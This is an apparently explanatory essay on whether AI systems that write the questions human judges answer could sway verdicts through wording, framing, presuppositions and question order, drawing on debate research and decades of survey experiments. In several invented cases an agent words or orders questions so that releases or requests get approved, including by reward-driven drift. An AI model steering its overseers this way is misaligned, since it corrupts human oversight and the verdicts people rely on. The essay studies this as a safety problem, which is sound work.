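# How far an AI system could sway human judges by choosing how questions are worded

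## When an AI system writes the questions that people judge

People supervise AI systems largely by answering questions about them. For example, a person picks the better of two chatbot replies, or decides whether to accept a coding agent's change to a program or send it back. In some of these settings, an AI system also writes the question. Survey experiments since the 1940s have shown that the wording and order of questions, and the answer options offered, can change people's answers even when the underlying issue is the same. An AI system that chooses the wording may therefore be able to sway the answer without stating anything false. Whether it could sway answers enough to matter, and what might prevent it, are open problems in AI safety research.

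The *asker* is the AI system that writes or selects the question. The *judge* is the person whose answer, called the *verdict*, decides an outcome, such as whether an AI system's work earns a reward in training.

### Why people judge AI work

Nobody has managed to write down precise rules for what people want from an AI system, but people can often say which of two particular outcomes is better (Irving and Askell, 2019, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*). Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a central method for training chatbots, builds on such comparisons. People compare responses to the same prompt, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and training then pushes the AI system towards responses that the reward model scores highly.

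People continue to judge AI systems after training. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied primarily on human evaluation.

All this works less well once the task is beyond the judge's ability. In *Cognitive Science*, a part of its research agenda, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gives the example of a model that writes code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. *Scalable oversight* is the general name for methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on work they could not check unaided.

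Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed one such method, *debate*, in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the empirical hypothesis that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

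Results on debate so far are mixed but not discouraging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% on unfamiliar scientific topics. Consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, brought no gain. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker language models as judges and found that debate beat consultancy on every task, but often did little better than letting the judge answer alone.

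### How a hard question becomes small ones

Debate is most promising when the original question is far too large for the judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that has written a big, complicated change to a program. A second system, acting as reviewer, claims that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The first system defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer picks one step, a call to a software library, and claims that the library doesn't behave as the first system said. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the documentation doesn't match the version in use. The judge then only has to check which version is in use, without having to understand the whole change.

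Irving and colleagues had already given an arithmetical version. Suppose one debater, Alice, states how many prime numbers there are below a very large number. She must also state how many are in the lower half of the range, which determines her count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of the counts for the two halves is also false, and her opponent, Bob, says which. They then divide that half in the same way and repeat until the range contains a single number. For a range of 2<sup>n</sup> numbers, this takes about *n* rounds, and the judge does some addition and tests whether one number is prime.

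Unlike whether a number is prime, the answers to most of the small questions that matter in practice can depend on how the question is worded. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of how relevant a certain experiment is for determining whether an AI system is scheming, that is, secretly working against its developers. Experts may disagree about that, although current protocols assume that one person can give a clear and correct judgement on each piece. In the mathematics of the 2018 proposal, the judge is a procedure *H* that takes a statement *q* and returns true or false. Two wordings of the same question are different inputs, and the formalism does not require *H* to return the same value for both.

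### Where AI systems write the questions

In a debate, the debaters' choices determine which small question reaches the judge, and the debaters also word that question. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol, one debater, the prover, both splits the problem into subclaims and chooses which to pursue.

A more familiar case is the clarifying question, which a coding agent or personal assistant asks partway through a task to find out what its user would like, usually with a short list of answers. The system writes the question and also decides which options the user is offered. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, saw a related danger in debates where the answer depends on what the judge wants. Debaters might need to gather information from the judge first, and could use those questions to get the judge to commit to a framing that leads to an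 answer against the judge's own interests.

The questions can also be requests for approval, as when an agent needs a person to agree before it deletes files, pays an invoice or publishes a program. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of every decision as the strongest but slowest form of human control, and notes that it turns into rubber-stamping as the volume grows. A judge with forty requests in the queue is likely to rely on the sentence at the top of each, which the agent wrote.

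An AI system that interviews someone about their values or opinions can choose the order of its questions and fit each one to the earlier answers. It keeps some of this influence over the sequence even when the person asks the questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a model's answers can steer which questions come next.

### One release, two questions

A decision can depend heavily on how a question is worded, as in this invented example. A coding agent has prepared a new version of a company's software, and one employee must decide whether to release it. The employee has a complete and accurate file on the new version. Of 412 automated tests, 409 pass, and the three that fail concern an old file format that few customers use. A colleague has reviewed every change except one, which affects the login page. The new version also fixes a security flaw that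 customers have complained about.

This file lets the agent ask either "Is there any reason to block this release?" or "Are you satisfied that this release is safe?" Whichever it asks, the company's system acts only on a "yes".

| The judge | "Is there any reason to block this release?" | "Are you satisfied that this release is safe?" |
|---|---|---|
| is sure the release is safe | No: it goes out | Yes: it goes out |
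| is sure the release is unsafe | Yes: the judge blocks it | No: it stays back |
| has doubts but no definite objection | "None I can name": it goes out | "Not yet": it stays back |
| does not answer | No objection: it goes out | No approval: it stays back |

A judge with a firm view reaches the same outcome under either question. If the judge has doubts or doesn't answer, the software is released under the first question and held back under the second. Suppose 30 of a hundred such employees are sure the release is safe, 10 are sure it is unsafe and 60 have doubts. The first question then leads to 90 releases and the second to 30, a difference equal to the number of doubters. With real people the difference would probably be smaller, because some doubters would take the unreviewed login change as a reason to block.

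A *split-ballot experiment* measures the real gap. In this type of survey, randomly chosen groups get different versions of one question, so a difference in answers is due to the version.

The doubtful judge makes no mistake here. Someone can know of no reason to block a release and still not be satisfied that it is safe, so "none I can name" and "not yet" are both honest and correct answers. The two questions place the burden of proof differently, and a company may reasonably want the first for a photo app and the second for hospital equipment. The problem arises when the agent that picks the question is also rewarded for getting its release accepted.

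### Wording apart from lying, arguing and withholding

If the agent had written that all 412 tests pass, it would have been lying, and anyone with access to the test results could have exposed the lie. If it had added a paragraph on why the login change is harmless, it would have been arguing. Arguments can also mislead judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) showed people AI debates about detective stories in which one side used devices such as jargon, extra length or logical fallacies. Taken together, these devices shifted verdicts towards the side that used them, although the evidence in the story was the same. Judges know to discount a debater's speech because it is openly an argument, but they may not think to discount a bare question, which doesn't look like one.

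In the release example, withholding evidence would mean leaving the login change out of the file. Withholding is a serious problem because, as Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) observe in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, a judge who sees no contrary evidence from a single adviser cannot easily tell whether none exists or the adviser is hiding it. But the file in the example is complete, and the two questions still lead to different outcomes. Rules that demand honesty do not prevent this. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) note in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that debaters who make only correct claims still choose which claims to present, how to frame them and in what order.

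Research on framing distinguishes two kinds of wording, and the difference affects what can be called manipulation. An *equivalency frame* is one of two logically equivalent wordings, such as "90% survive" and "10% die". For the release, "409 of 412 tests pass" and "3 of 412 tests fail" are such a pair. If a judge would approve the release after reading one but hold it back after reading the other, something has gone wrong, since each statement follows from the other.

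An *emphasis frame* changes what the judge thinks about by drawing attention to one true consideration among several. Two examples are "Customers are waiting for the security repair; should this release go out?" and "Nobody has reviewed the login change; should this release go out?" The release questions in the table are closer to this kind, since the first question in the table will lead a judge to look for defects and the second to look for assurance.

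Emphasis is much harder to condemn. The two verdicts can differ without contradiction, and a reminder of the unreviewed login change, which a conscientious colleague would mention, may well improve the judge's decision. Every question also brings up some things and leaves out others, so there is no wording free of emphasis to compare the others with.

For this reason, a test for manipulation has to look at why the asker chose a wording. A wording is manipulative, in the sense that matters for oversight, if the asker chose it because it moves the verdict and not because it makes the matter clearer. An asker that picks its words for clarity has no reason to change them when its reward changes. One can therefore test an agent by rewarding it for releases held back instead of releases accepted, and checking whether it switches from the first question to the second.

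The agent could come to choose the first question without planning to. Suppose that early in training it picks between the two questions almost at random when it ends a report. Each accepted release earns a reward, and each reward makes the behaviour that preceded it a little more likely. Among the hundred invented employees, the first question earns three times as many rewards as the second, so over many rounds the agent settles on it. The agent doesn't need to understand the judge or want to mislead. Irving and Askell make the same point about misleading answers in general, arguing that a system that learns from human data may have no notion of truth apart from what people rate as best. Weak judges can't be relied on to correct the drift. In one experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a single AI adviser chose which answer to defend, and the judge, also a model, was equally convinced whether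 the choice was right or wrong.

### Human error as a research problem

Irving and Askell proposed in their February 2019 essay to start with people as both debaters and judges, because language models were still too weak to hold a useful debate. They thought debate could help strong judges reason beyond their own powers but worsen the biases of weak judges, and nobody knew which group ordinary people belonged to. They wanted researchers to study which kinds of question people answer well, so that developers could switch to "reliable formulations", such as stating probability problems in terms of frequencies. In one of the informal trials, a judge misunderstood a question even though nobody was trying to exploit it. Two experts were debating a problem in theoretical computer science before this judge, a layperson, who sided with the liar because of the misunderstanding. The honest expert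 never noticed it and so never corrected it.

UK AISI took up the theme in 2025 and credits the essay. In its agenda, it treats "systematic human error" as a design problem. The problem is how a developer should collect and combine verdicts from judges with limited attention, biases and moral blind spots so that the resulting system is still good. It has also sketched a formal model in which people are wrong on some small, unknown share of questions. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) puts "biased and context-sensitive judgement" first among five bottlenecks in human supervision.

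Psychologists have studied such errors for decades, but *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal from largely the same group, remarks that researchers have rarely applied this work to the judging of open-ended text. In its agenda, UK AISI also asks for experiments on how small changes to the inputs of an oversight protocol affect its results when people take part, and lists this among questions on which it knew of no earlier work. Rewording a question without changing the facts is a very small change of this kind.

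## How the words of a question change the answer

Most of the evidence on wording comes from split-ballot experiments, which give each half of a sample a different wording of the same question. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, point out that a question of fact, such as someone's hourly pay last September, has a true answer that a researcher could in principle look up. An opinion has no such answer, so a gap between the two halves shows that the wording matters but seldom shows which wording is better. Verdicts on AI work cover matters of fact, such as whether a function returns the wrong value, and matters that are partly opinion, such as whether a release is safe enough.

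### Words with a reputation

The best-known example concerns spending on the poor. The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, asks whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on various things. In 1985, 64.7% of people asked about "assistance to the poor" answered "too little", against 19.3% of those asked about "welfare". Smith (1987), in *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter*, gathered similar comparisons from several survey organisations and found an average gap of 39 percentage points.

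The two phrases have different connotations, or associations beyond what they refer to. Smith tested whether race and waste were among the associations that set "welfare" apart. Answers about welfare tracked people's racial attitudes about as closely as answers about the poor did, which counts against the idea that "welfare" is a code word for race. On a scale of association from −1 to 1, the averages in 1985 were 0.254 for welfare and 0.246 for the poor. The evidence on waste came from views on taxes. People who opposed more spending on welfare tended to think their own taxes were too high, while people who opposed more spending on the poor were slightly less likely than others to think so. Smith concluded that "welfare" also makes people think of fraud and bureaucracy. This evidence is indirect because the surveys had no question about waste. The link between welfare and taxes was also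 missing in 1985.

The gap was still there in 2010. The Shanker Institute's *Why Do Most Americans Support "Assistance To The Poor" But Oppose "Welfare"?* reports that about two-thirds of that year's respondents wanted more spent on "assistance to the poor," and about a quarter wanted more spent on "welfare."

In June 2024, the polling company YouGov asked half of a sample about "welfare" and the other half about "assistance", and found no significant difference. With about 555 people in each half, the poll could have missed a gap of five points, but hardly one of 39. The likeliest explanation is that the question named the recipients, so people didn't have to picture their own and the word "welfare" had less effect. According to YouGov's *Government Welfare* (2024), the main question was whether the government provides too much, too little or the right amount of welfare (or assistance) to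 each of 25 groups, including veterans, immigrants and "people who are poor". Both versions therefore included the word "poor", whereas in 1985 only one did. With the two halves combined, 56% thought that people who are poor do not get enough, which would be unlikely if half the sample had reacted to "welfare" as Americans did in the 1980s.

The word "welfare" may also put people off less than it once did. Another possible explanation is the question itself. The Scholars Strategy Network's *What Americans Think about Poverty and How to Reduce It* notes that the gap is especially large when the question is about spending, and YouGov asked about the amount provided. In an AP-NORC poll (2025), 54% of Americans still thought the government spends too little on "assistance for those in need", but that poll had no "welfare" version for comparison. Running the 1985 and 2024 pairs of questions on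 the same sample would separate these explanations.

It is hard to guess in advance which synonyms matter. Smith mentions that 46% of Americans had a great deal of confidence in "colleges" but only 29% in "professors". *Lack of Replication or Generalization?* (Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues, 2022) lists further cases from older research. More people backed spending on "dealing with drug addiction" than on "drug rehabilitation", but replacing "abortion" with "end pregnancy" made no difference. An AI agent that has patched a program could call the patch a "workaround" or a "compatibility fix", and it would take a trial to find out which term gets more approvals and by how much.

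### Forbidding and not allowing

In a study Rugg published in 1941, half of the respondents answered the question "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" and the other half answered the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow". Not allowing something means forbidding it, so the share saying "no" to the first version should match the share saying "yes" to the second. However, *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* reports that 75% would not allow the speeches but only 54% would forbid them. Schuman and Presser confirmed the asymmetry in their 1981 book *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*.

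Rugg's explanation, quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, was that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more apparent. *Not forbidding isn’t allowing*, a later paper reporting four experiments with 1,008 German adults, attributes the gap to indifferent respondents, who say "no" to either question because they want neither to forbid the thing nor to endorse it. Rugg's figures can be read this way. If 54% wanted a ban and 25% wanted to permit the speeches, the remaining 21% would say "no" to both questions, which counts against the speeches under "allow" and in favour of them under "forbid". These people are in the same position as the doubtful employees in the release example.

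*The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* goes further and argues that people with similar attitudes translate them into the available answers differently depending on the verb. Saying "yes, forbid it" is a stronger act than saying "no, don't allow it", so it takes a stronger opinion. On this account, the verb changes how strong an opinion a judge needs to say "yes", but not the opinion itself.

Silber and colleagues report that an international project repeated Rugg's experiment in 36 samples across ten countries and seven languages, and found the same asymmetry. Their own experiment tested a milder change in wording, also from Schuman and Presser. One version of the question asked whether a person who wants to make a speech against churches and religion should be "allowed to speak", and the other asked whether he should be "allowed the freedom to speak". In 1974 the extra words had raised approval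 in the United States from 65.8% to 71.7%. Between 2013 and 2015 Silber and colleagues put both versions to 23,370 people in eleven countries, with samples drawn to represent each population.

| Country | Change in approval when the question mentions freedom (percentage points) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany (two surveys) | +4.3 and +8.0 | Yes, both |
| Taiwan | +5.8 | Yes |
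| Netherlands | +4.1 | Yes |
| Canada | +3.5 | Yes |
| United States (two surveys combined) | +2.8 | Yes |
| Norway | +1.9 | No |
| Sweden | +1.2 | No |
| Denmark | +0.5 | No |
| Iceland | −0.1 | No |
| United Kingdom | −0.2 | No |
| France | −0.9 | No |

Silber and colleagues think that this two-word emphasis frame works where people prize freedom. The average change in approval was 3.8 points in countries whose national anthem mentions freedom and 0.2 in the others. They found the same pattern with survey data on values, though only for eight countries, which is very few for a statistical model with three explanatory factors. There was also little room for approval to rise, since between 79% and 94% of people already approved without the extra words. In the countries where the effect appeared, it was weaker among highly educated people, who may have been thinking about free speech already,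 while for everyone else the wording served as a reminder.

The verb in a question may also affect how people respond to arguments. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* describes three experiments, with 655 participants, on genetically modified organisms, euthanasia and barbecues in public places. Participants read arguments for and against. Those considering whether to forbid something judged the two sides more evenly, and moved further from their original opinion, than those considering whether to allow it. If this carries over to debate, the wording of the opening question could influence how the judge reads the arguments that follow.

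### Saved and lost

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the sure option. A second group was offered the same two programmes, described by how many people would die: either 400 people would die, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the sure option.

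Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky had published two years earlier, explains the reversal. First, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which the wording sets. "Saved" sets it at everyone dead, and "die" sets it at everyone alive. Second, each additional life saved or lost counts for a little less than the one before. Suppose the size of a gain or loss in people's minds grows with the square root of the number of lives. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth 14.1, while a one-third chance of saving 600 (worth 24.5) is worth only 8.2, so people prefer the sure option. For losses, 400 certain deaths are worth −20, while a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths is worth −16.3, so people prefer the gamble.

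People judging AI work more often consider a single fact that can be worded positively or negatively, such as the share of tests that a program passes or fails. They rarely choose between a sure thing and a gamble. In *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions*, Sahn, Stoker and Lerman tested positive and negative wordings on 3,510 Americans in January 2020, using real problems in which about 80% of cases turn out well. Some participants read that 80% of Americans live close enough to a hospital to get adequate care in an emergency, and others read that 20% live too far away. Similar pairs covered school graduation, drinking water and plastic in fish.

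Presenting the bad side of the fact made people angrier by 0.67 points on a seven-point scale, or 0.36 standard deviations (SD), about a third of the normal spread of people's answers. They were also more worried and thought the problem more serious. The effect on how much priority they thought the government should give the problem was smaller, at 0.16 SD. Other participants judged a policy to improve matters, described either as raising the good share from 80% to 90% or as cutting the bad share from 20% to 10%. The wording made no detectable difference to support for the policy on any of the four issues.

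This is mildly reassuring for oversight, since approving a policy is closer to giving a verdict than feeling angry is. But both versions of each policy description also gave the same price, $10 billion a year, and the same details of how the policy would work, and people may have been judging those. In an older experiment that Sahn and colleagues recount, wording did change people's choice between two economic policies that differed in employment and inflation. Given unemployment rates of 10% and 5%, 64% chose the policy with more jobs, but given the equivalent employment rates of 90% and 95%, only 46% did. The difference looks larger in the unemployment figures because 5 is half of 10, while 95 is close to 90.

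These reactions can be reasonable on the "information leakage" account, which Sahn and colleagues also discuss. According to this account, people tend to mention the good side of a fact when things are going well and the bad side when they are going badly. Sports commentators, for example, talk about a strong team's wins and a weak team's losses. A listener who hears "20% fail" can reasonably guess that 20% is worse than usual. This kind of inference serves people well as long as speakers choose their words in the ordinary way. But an asker rewarded for approvals would have a reason to write "80% pass" even when 80% was terrible, and a judge who inferred that 80% was better than usual would be wrong.

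Models that serve as judges can have the same weakness. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave the disease problem and three similar scenarios to six language models, none of them among today's strongest. When the models had nothing else to read, they chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often under loss wording than under gain wording. The gap shrank in every model that could first read two short cards about the options, but most of the cards' content favoured the safe option. Among 198 students given the same scenarios, choices differed by 19 points between the gain and loss scenarios when students had read at most one card, and showed no clear difference when they had read more. But the students chose how much to read and always saw the gain scenarios first, so the experiment can't show that reading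 protected them.

### What a question takes for granted

A question can also treat a claim as settled before the judge has accepted it. Linguists call this a presupposition. Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students short films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they hit each other, using a different verb for each group. The average estimate was about 41 miles per hour for "smashed", 39 for "collided", 38 for "bumped", 34 for "hit" and 32 for "contacted".

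Only nine students were given each verb, so the exact figures don't deserve much weight. But speed, unlike an opinion on welfare, has a true value, and the students had little idea of it. The verb affected their estimates more than the cars' actual speed did. In the four films whose real speeds Loftus and Palmer knew, the cars were travelling at 20 to 40 miles per hour, but the average estimates all fell between 36 and 40.

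Loftus and Palmer also tested whether "smashed" changed what students remembered or only nudged unsure students towards a higher speed estimate. They showed another film to 150 students and asked some of them about speed, using either "smashed" or "hit". A week later, they asked everyone whether they had seen any broken glass. The film showed none, but 32% of the students who had read "smashed" remembered glass, compared with 14% of those who had read "hit" and 12% of those who had not been asked about speed. The question seems to have become part of what they remembered.

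An AI could similarly ask a judge, "How much did the reviewer's change slow the program down?" when the judge has not established that it slowed the program down at all. The question contains no claim that the judge could mark as false. A careful judge can still reject the premise, but has to notice it first. Researchers have since tested how well leading questions from chatbots work on witnesses.

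### "Do you agree that ...?"

In 1974 and 1982, the General Social Survey asked half of its respondents whether they agreed that most men are better suited emotionally for politics than most women. The other half had to choose whether men were better suited, women were better suited, or both were equally suited. *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (Schuman and Scott, 1988) reports that in 1974, 47.0% said men were better suited when asked to agree or disagree, compared with 33.1% when given the three options. In 1982 the figures were 37.7% and 24.4%.

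The gap was widest among people with less than twelve years of schooling, at 23 points in 1974 and 22 in 1982. Among those with more than twelve years, it was 11 points in 1974 and 4 in 1982. Part of the gap may come from the new options rather than from a tendency to agree, because someone who had never considered "equally suited" might choose it after hearing it.

A cleaner test uses two opposite statements. Kalton and Schuman describe one from Schuman and Presser, in which one group had to agree or disagree that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and another group that social conditions are more to blame than individuals. In the first group, 59.6% agreed, but in the second, only 43.2% disagreed. The second figure should have been at least as large as the first, because people who blame individuals more should disagree with the second statement, and so should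 people who blame both equally. The most likely explanation is agreement bias, a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content.

Politeness may be one cause, and effort is probably another. Someone who reads a single statement naturally starts by looking for reasons it might be true, and a person in a hurry stops after finding one. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* reviews research consistent with this, which found that people pay more attention to an option's good points when they have to choose one and to its bad points when they have to reject one. A judge who has to choose between two statements tries to confirm each in turn.

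Kalton and Schuman report that turning "Do you favour X?" into "Do you favour or oppose X?" generally makes only a small difference to the answers, whereas spelling out a real alternative often makes a large one. So an agent that adds "or not" to "Do you agree that this release is ready?" has hardly changed the question. Asking "Is this release ready, or should a colleague review the login page first?" would change it much more, partly by bringing up something new to think about.

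### Answers built on the spot

Many of these results make sense if people often have no finished opinion to report. In the best-known version of this idea, Zaller and Feldman's *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), people hold many loose, sometimes conflicting considerations on a subject and answer from the few that a question brings to mind. Morris (2026), in *How you word a poll question can have a large impact*, similarly describes American voters as holding competing instincts that turn into a position only when a question forces a choice. The same idea lies behind priming. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains that a researcher primes people by making a topic salient, to influence the considerations they have "at the top of their head" when they answer a question about something else.

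People can form answers from very little information. Kalton and Schuman cite two experiments in which 30% of respondents gave an opinion on proposed laws that hardly anybody could have heard of.

On this account, wording could change a judge's verdict without adding to or changing the considerations the judge holds. Suppose a judge has three considerations in favour of a release and two against, and answers from whichever comes to mind first. If each is equally likely to come first, the judge approves 60% of the time. If a different wording makes each unfavourable consideration twice as likely to come first as each favourable one, approval falls to three chances in seven, or 43%. A judge whose considerations all favoured the same verdict would give that verdict under either wording.

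This fits "welfare", "freedom" and the 80/20 wordings quite well. It fits "forbid" less well if *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* is right that the choice between "forbid" and "allow" changes only how people express their opinion, not the opinion itself. An asker may therefore have two separate ways to influence a verdict, by changing what the judge thinks about and by changing what the judge's "yes" means.

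People's answers still reflect opinions they hold, even when the wording shifts them. In Schuman and Scott's data, the share who thought men better suited to politics fell by 9.3 points between 1974 and 1982 on one form of the question and by 8.7 points on the other. Silber and colleagues found that the eleven countries kept almost the same order and spacing with and without the word "freedom" (a correlation of 0.90). In both studies, wording changed the overall level of the answers but had little effect on the differences between years or countries. Survey researchers rely on this and compare only answers to identical questions. A company that reviewed AI work with one fixed question could likewise learn which releases its staff trusted more, even if the overall approval rate meant little. It would lose that ability if the agents submitting the work could each choose their own wording.

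### Whether two wordings ask the same thing

One objection to much of this evidence is that changing a question's wording can also change its meaning. As the Shanker Institute points out, some respondents may know that welfare is only one form of assistance to the poor. Somebody who wants more public housing and fewer cash payments can consistently say that "too little" is spent on assistance to the poor and "too much" on welfare. Silber and colleagues likewise consider both wordings in their own experiment legitimate but different in meaning.

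Sometimes people answer two versions of a question differently because the versions ask about different things. In Morris's poll, 45% of Americans supported an "amnesty" for people who had entered the country illegally, and 76% supported a "path to citizenship" for undocumented immigrants who had lived in the country for at least ten years, paid taxes and passed a background check. The first question mentioned none of these conditions. Morris attributes the whole difference to wording, but someone could consistently support the second policy and reject the first.

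The objection is about half right for "welfare". If the word makes people think of fraud, as Smith argued, then those who hear it are partly judging how the government runs its programmes, rather than only whether the poor need help. The evidence is weaker for the suggestion that they prefer other programmes. Food stamps were about as unpopular as welfare in the surveys Smith collected, and YouGov's result suggests that people treat "welfare" and "assistance" as much the same thing once they know who is receiving it.

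The objection doesn't explain the other results. A difference in meaning doesn't account for the answers to the mirrored statements about crime, and saying that 80% of people live close enough to a hospital is equivalent to saying that 20% don't. In Loftus and Palmer's study, the verb in the question didn't change how fast the filmed cars had been going. The disease problem is slightly weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because "200 people will be saved" leaves open what happens to the other 400, and a reader might suppose that some of them survive.

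Where the objection succeeds, the judge isn't being inconsistent, but the verdict may still be unsafe to use. Smith worried that a politician who saw only the "welfare" figures might cut programmes that most voters wanted to keep. Every respondent would have answered sensibly, but the politician would have mistaken answers about welfare for answers about the poor. A company makes the same mistake if it records an employee's "none I can name" as a finding that the release is safe.

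## How earlier questions and the answer options change the answer

Even if a company fixed the wording of every question its agents ask people, the agents might still choose what to ask beforehand and which answers to offer, and either choice can change the verdict. An *order effect* is a change in an answer caused by an earlier question or by the order of the answer options.

### One poll in two orders

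In September 1997, the polling company Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether they thought President Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and asked the same about Vice President Al Gore. Half heard the Clinton question first and half heard the Gore question first. Among people who answered yes or no, 76% trusted Gore when his question came first, but only 67% did when it came after Clinton's. Trust in Clinton rose from 53% when his question came first to 59% when it came second. Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, also give the figures with undecided people included, where Gore fell from 68% to 60% and Clinton rose from 50% to 57%.

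This was one of four Gallup experiments that Moore reviewed in 2002, and each had a different pattern. The figures below leave out undecided people.

| Subject of the two questions | When asked first | When asked second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are Clinton and Gore honest and trustworthy? | Clinton 53%, Gore 76% | Clinton 59%, Gore 67% | The gap narrowed |
| Are the Republican politicians Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole honest and trustworthy? | Gingrich 48%, Dole 69% | Gingrich 41%, Dole 71% | The gap widened |
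| Do many or almost all white people dislike black people, and the reverse? | White people 42%, black people 46% | White people 54%, black people 56% | Both rose |
| Should the banned baseball players Pete Rose and Joe Jackson be eligible for the Hall of Fame? | Rose 66%, Jackson 48% | Rose 54%, Jackson 36% | Both fell |

An answer can move towards the one before it (*assimilation*), as Gore's rating did after the question about Clinton, or away from it (*contrast*), as Gingrich's did after the question about Dole. Moore explained the Clinton and Gore result by saying that people saw the two men as very similar. That is plausible, but Gingrich and Dole also belonged to the same party, and their ratings moved apart. It would have been hard to predict which pair would show which effect, so an asker that wanted to use question order would probably have to test the order first.

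The direction of the effect is easier to guess when the earlier question brings up something plainly good or bad. *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* cites a December 2008 poll in which 78% of people said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country. The share was 88% among people who had just answered a question about how George W. Bush was doing as president. This fits the idea that people answer from whatever considerations come to mind. In the release example, the agent could first ask the employee how many customers had complained about the security flaw, then ask whether the new version should go out.

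### Treating two sides alike

In 1948, 37% of Americans said that the United States should let Communist reporters in to send news back to their own countries. The figure was 73% among people who had first been asked whether a communist country like Russia should admit American reporters. Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, attribute this to a norm of even-handedness. People who have just claimed a right for their own side find it awkward to refuse it to the other side.

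Stark and colleagues repeated a similar experiment from 1947, in which respondents answered separate questions about whether labour unions and businesses should be free to spend money to help or defeat political candidates. In 1947, support for spending by businesses rose from 13% to 24% when the question about unions came first, and support for spending by unions fell from 23% to 16% when the question about businesses came first.

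If even-handedness was the cause, the effect should appear only where people already favour one side, since otherwise there is no unfairness to correct. The new data, from 11 samples in ten countries between 2013 and 2015, fit this prediction in every country except Iceland. In the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, unions were more popular, and support for businesses rose by 4 to 6 percentage points when the question about businesses came second. Danes and Taiwanese preferred businesses, and their support for unions rose by about 5 points when the question about unions came second. Germans, Norwegians and Swedes viewed the two about equally, and order made no difference.

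The other experiment in the study is harder to explain. In 1979, researchers asked people in the United States whether a married woman who wants no more children should be able to get a legal abortion. When this question came first, 61% said yes, but 48% did when it followed a question about a pregnancy with a strong chance of a serious defect in the baby. Order did not affect answers to the question about the defect. Stark and colleagues also found a drop in 13 of 14 samples from 12 countries, with Japan the exception, although one of the two American results was borderline. The drop ranged from 3 percentage points in Sweden to 21 in Germany.

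One explanation is contrast, where wanting no more children seems a weaker reason just after a stronger one. Another is subtraction, where people take the later question to exclude the case they have just considered. Both explanations require people to find the defect a better reason than wanting no more children. But people in Denmark, Norway and Sweden found the two reasons about equally good, and support still fell. The effect is well established in many countries, but nobody knows quite why it happens.

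Schaeffer and Presser (2003), in *The Science of Asking Questions*, mention that question order may matter less when people see the questions than when they hear them. That would limit how far AI systems that communicate in writing could sway judges this way. But most of Stark and colleagues' samples answered online, and question order still affected their answers.

An agent could use a judge's wish to be even-handed to influence a decision without saying anything untrue. Suppose the agent wants permission to correct its report after the deadline. It could first ask the judge whether the reviewer, another AI system, should be free to correct mistakes in its review. A judge who says yes will find it harder to refuse the agent. The judge may decide better this way, because treating two parties alike is often right. But the agent would ask the first question only when it expected the answer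 to help its case.

### How many people give two different answers

Order effects seem to follow a rule, at least when two yes-or-no questions come one straight after the other. Call the questions A and B. The *QQ equality* (short for "quantum question") says that the share of people who answer the two questions differently is the same in both orders:

*p*(A yes, then B no) + *p*(A no, then B yes) = *p*(B yes, then A no) + *p*(B no, then A yes)

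Here *p* is the share of people who give that pair of answers. The left side is for people who were asked A first, and the right side is for those who were asked B first. Wang and Busemeyer published the full results for Clinton and Gore, so the rule is easy to check.

| Pair of answers | Clinton first (447 people) | Gore first (432 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 48.99% | 56.25% |
| Clinton yes, Gore no | 4.47% | 2.55% |
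| Clinton no, Gore yes | 17.67% | 19.91% |
| No to both | 28.86% | 21.30% |

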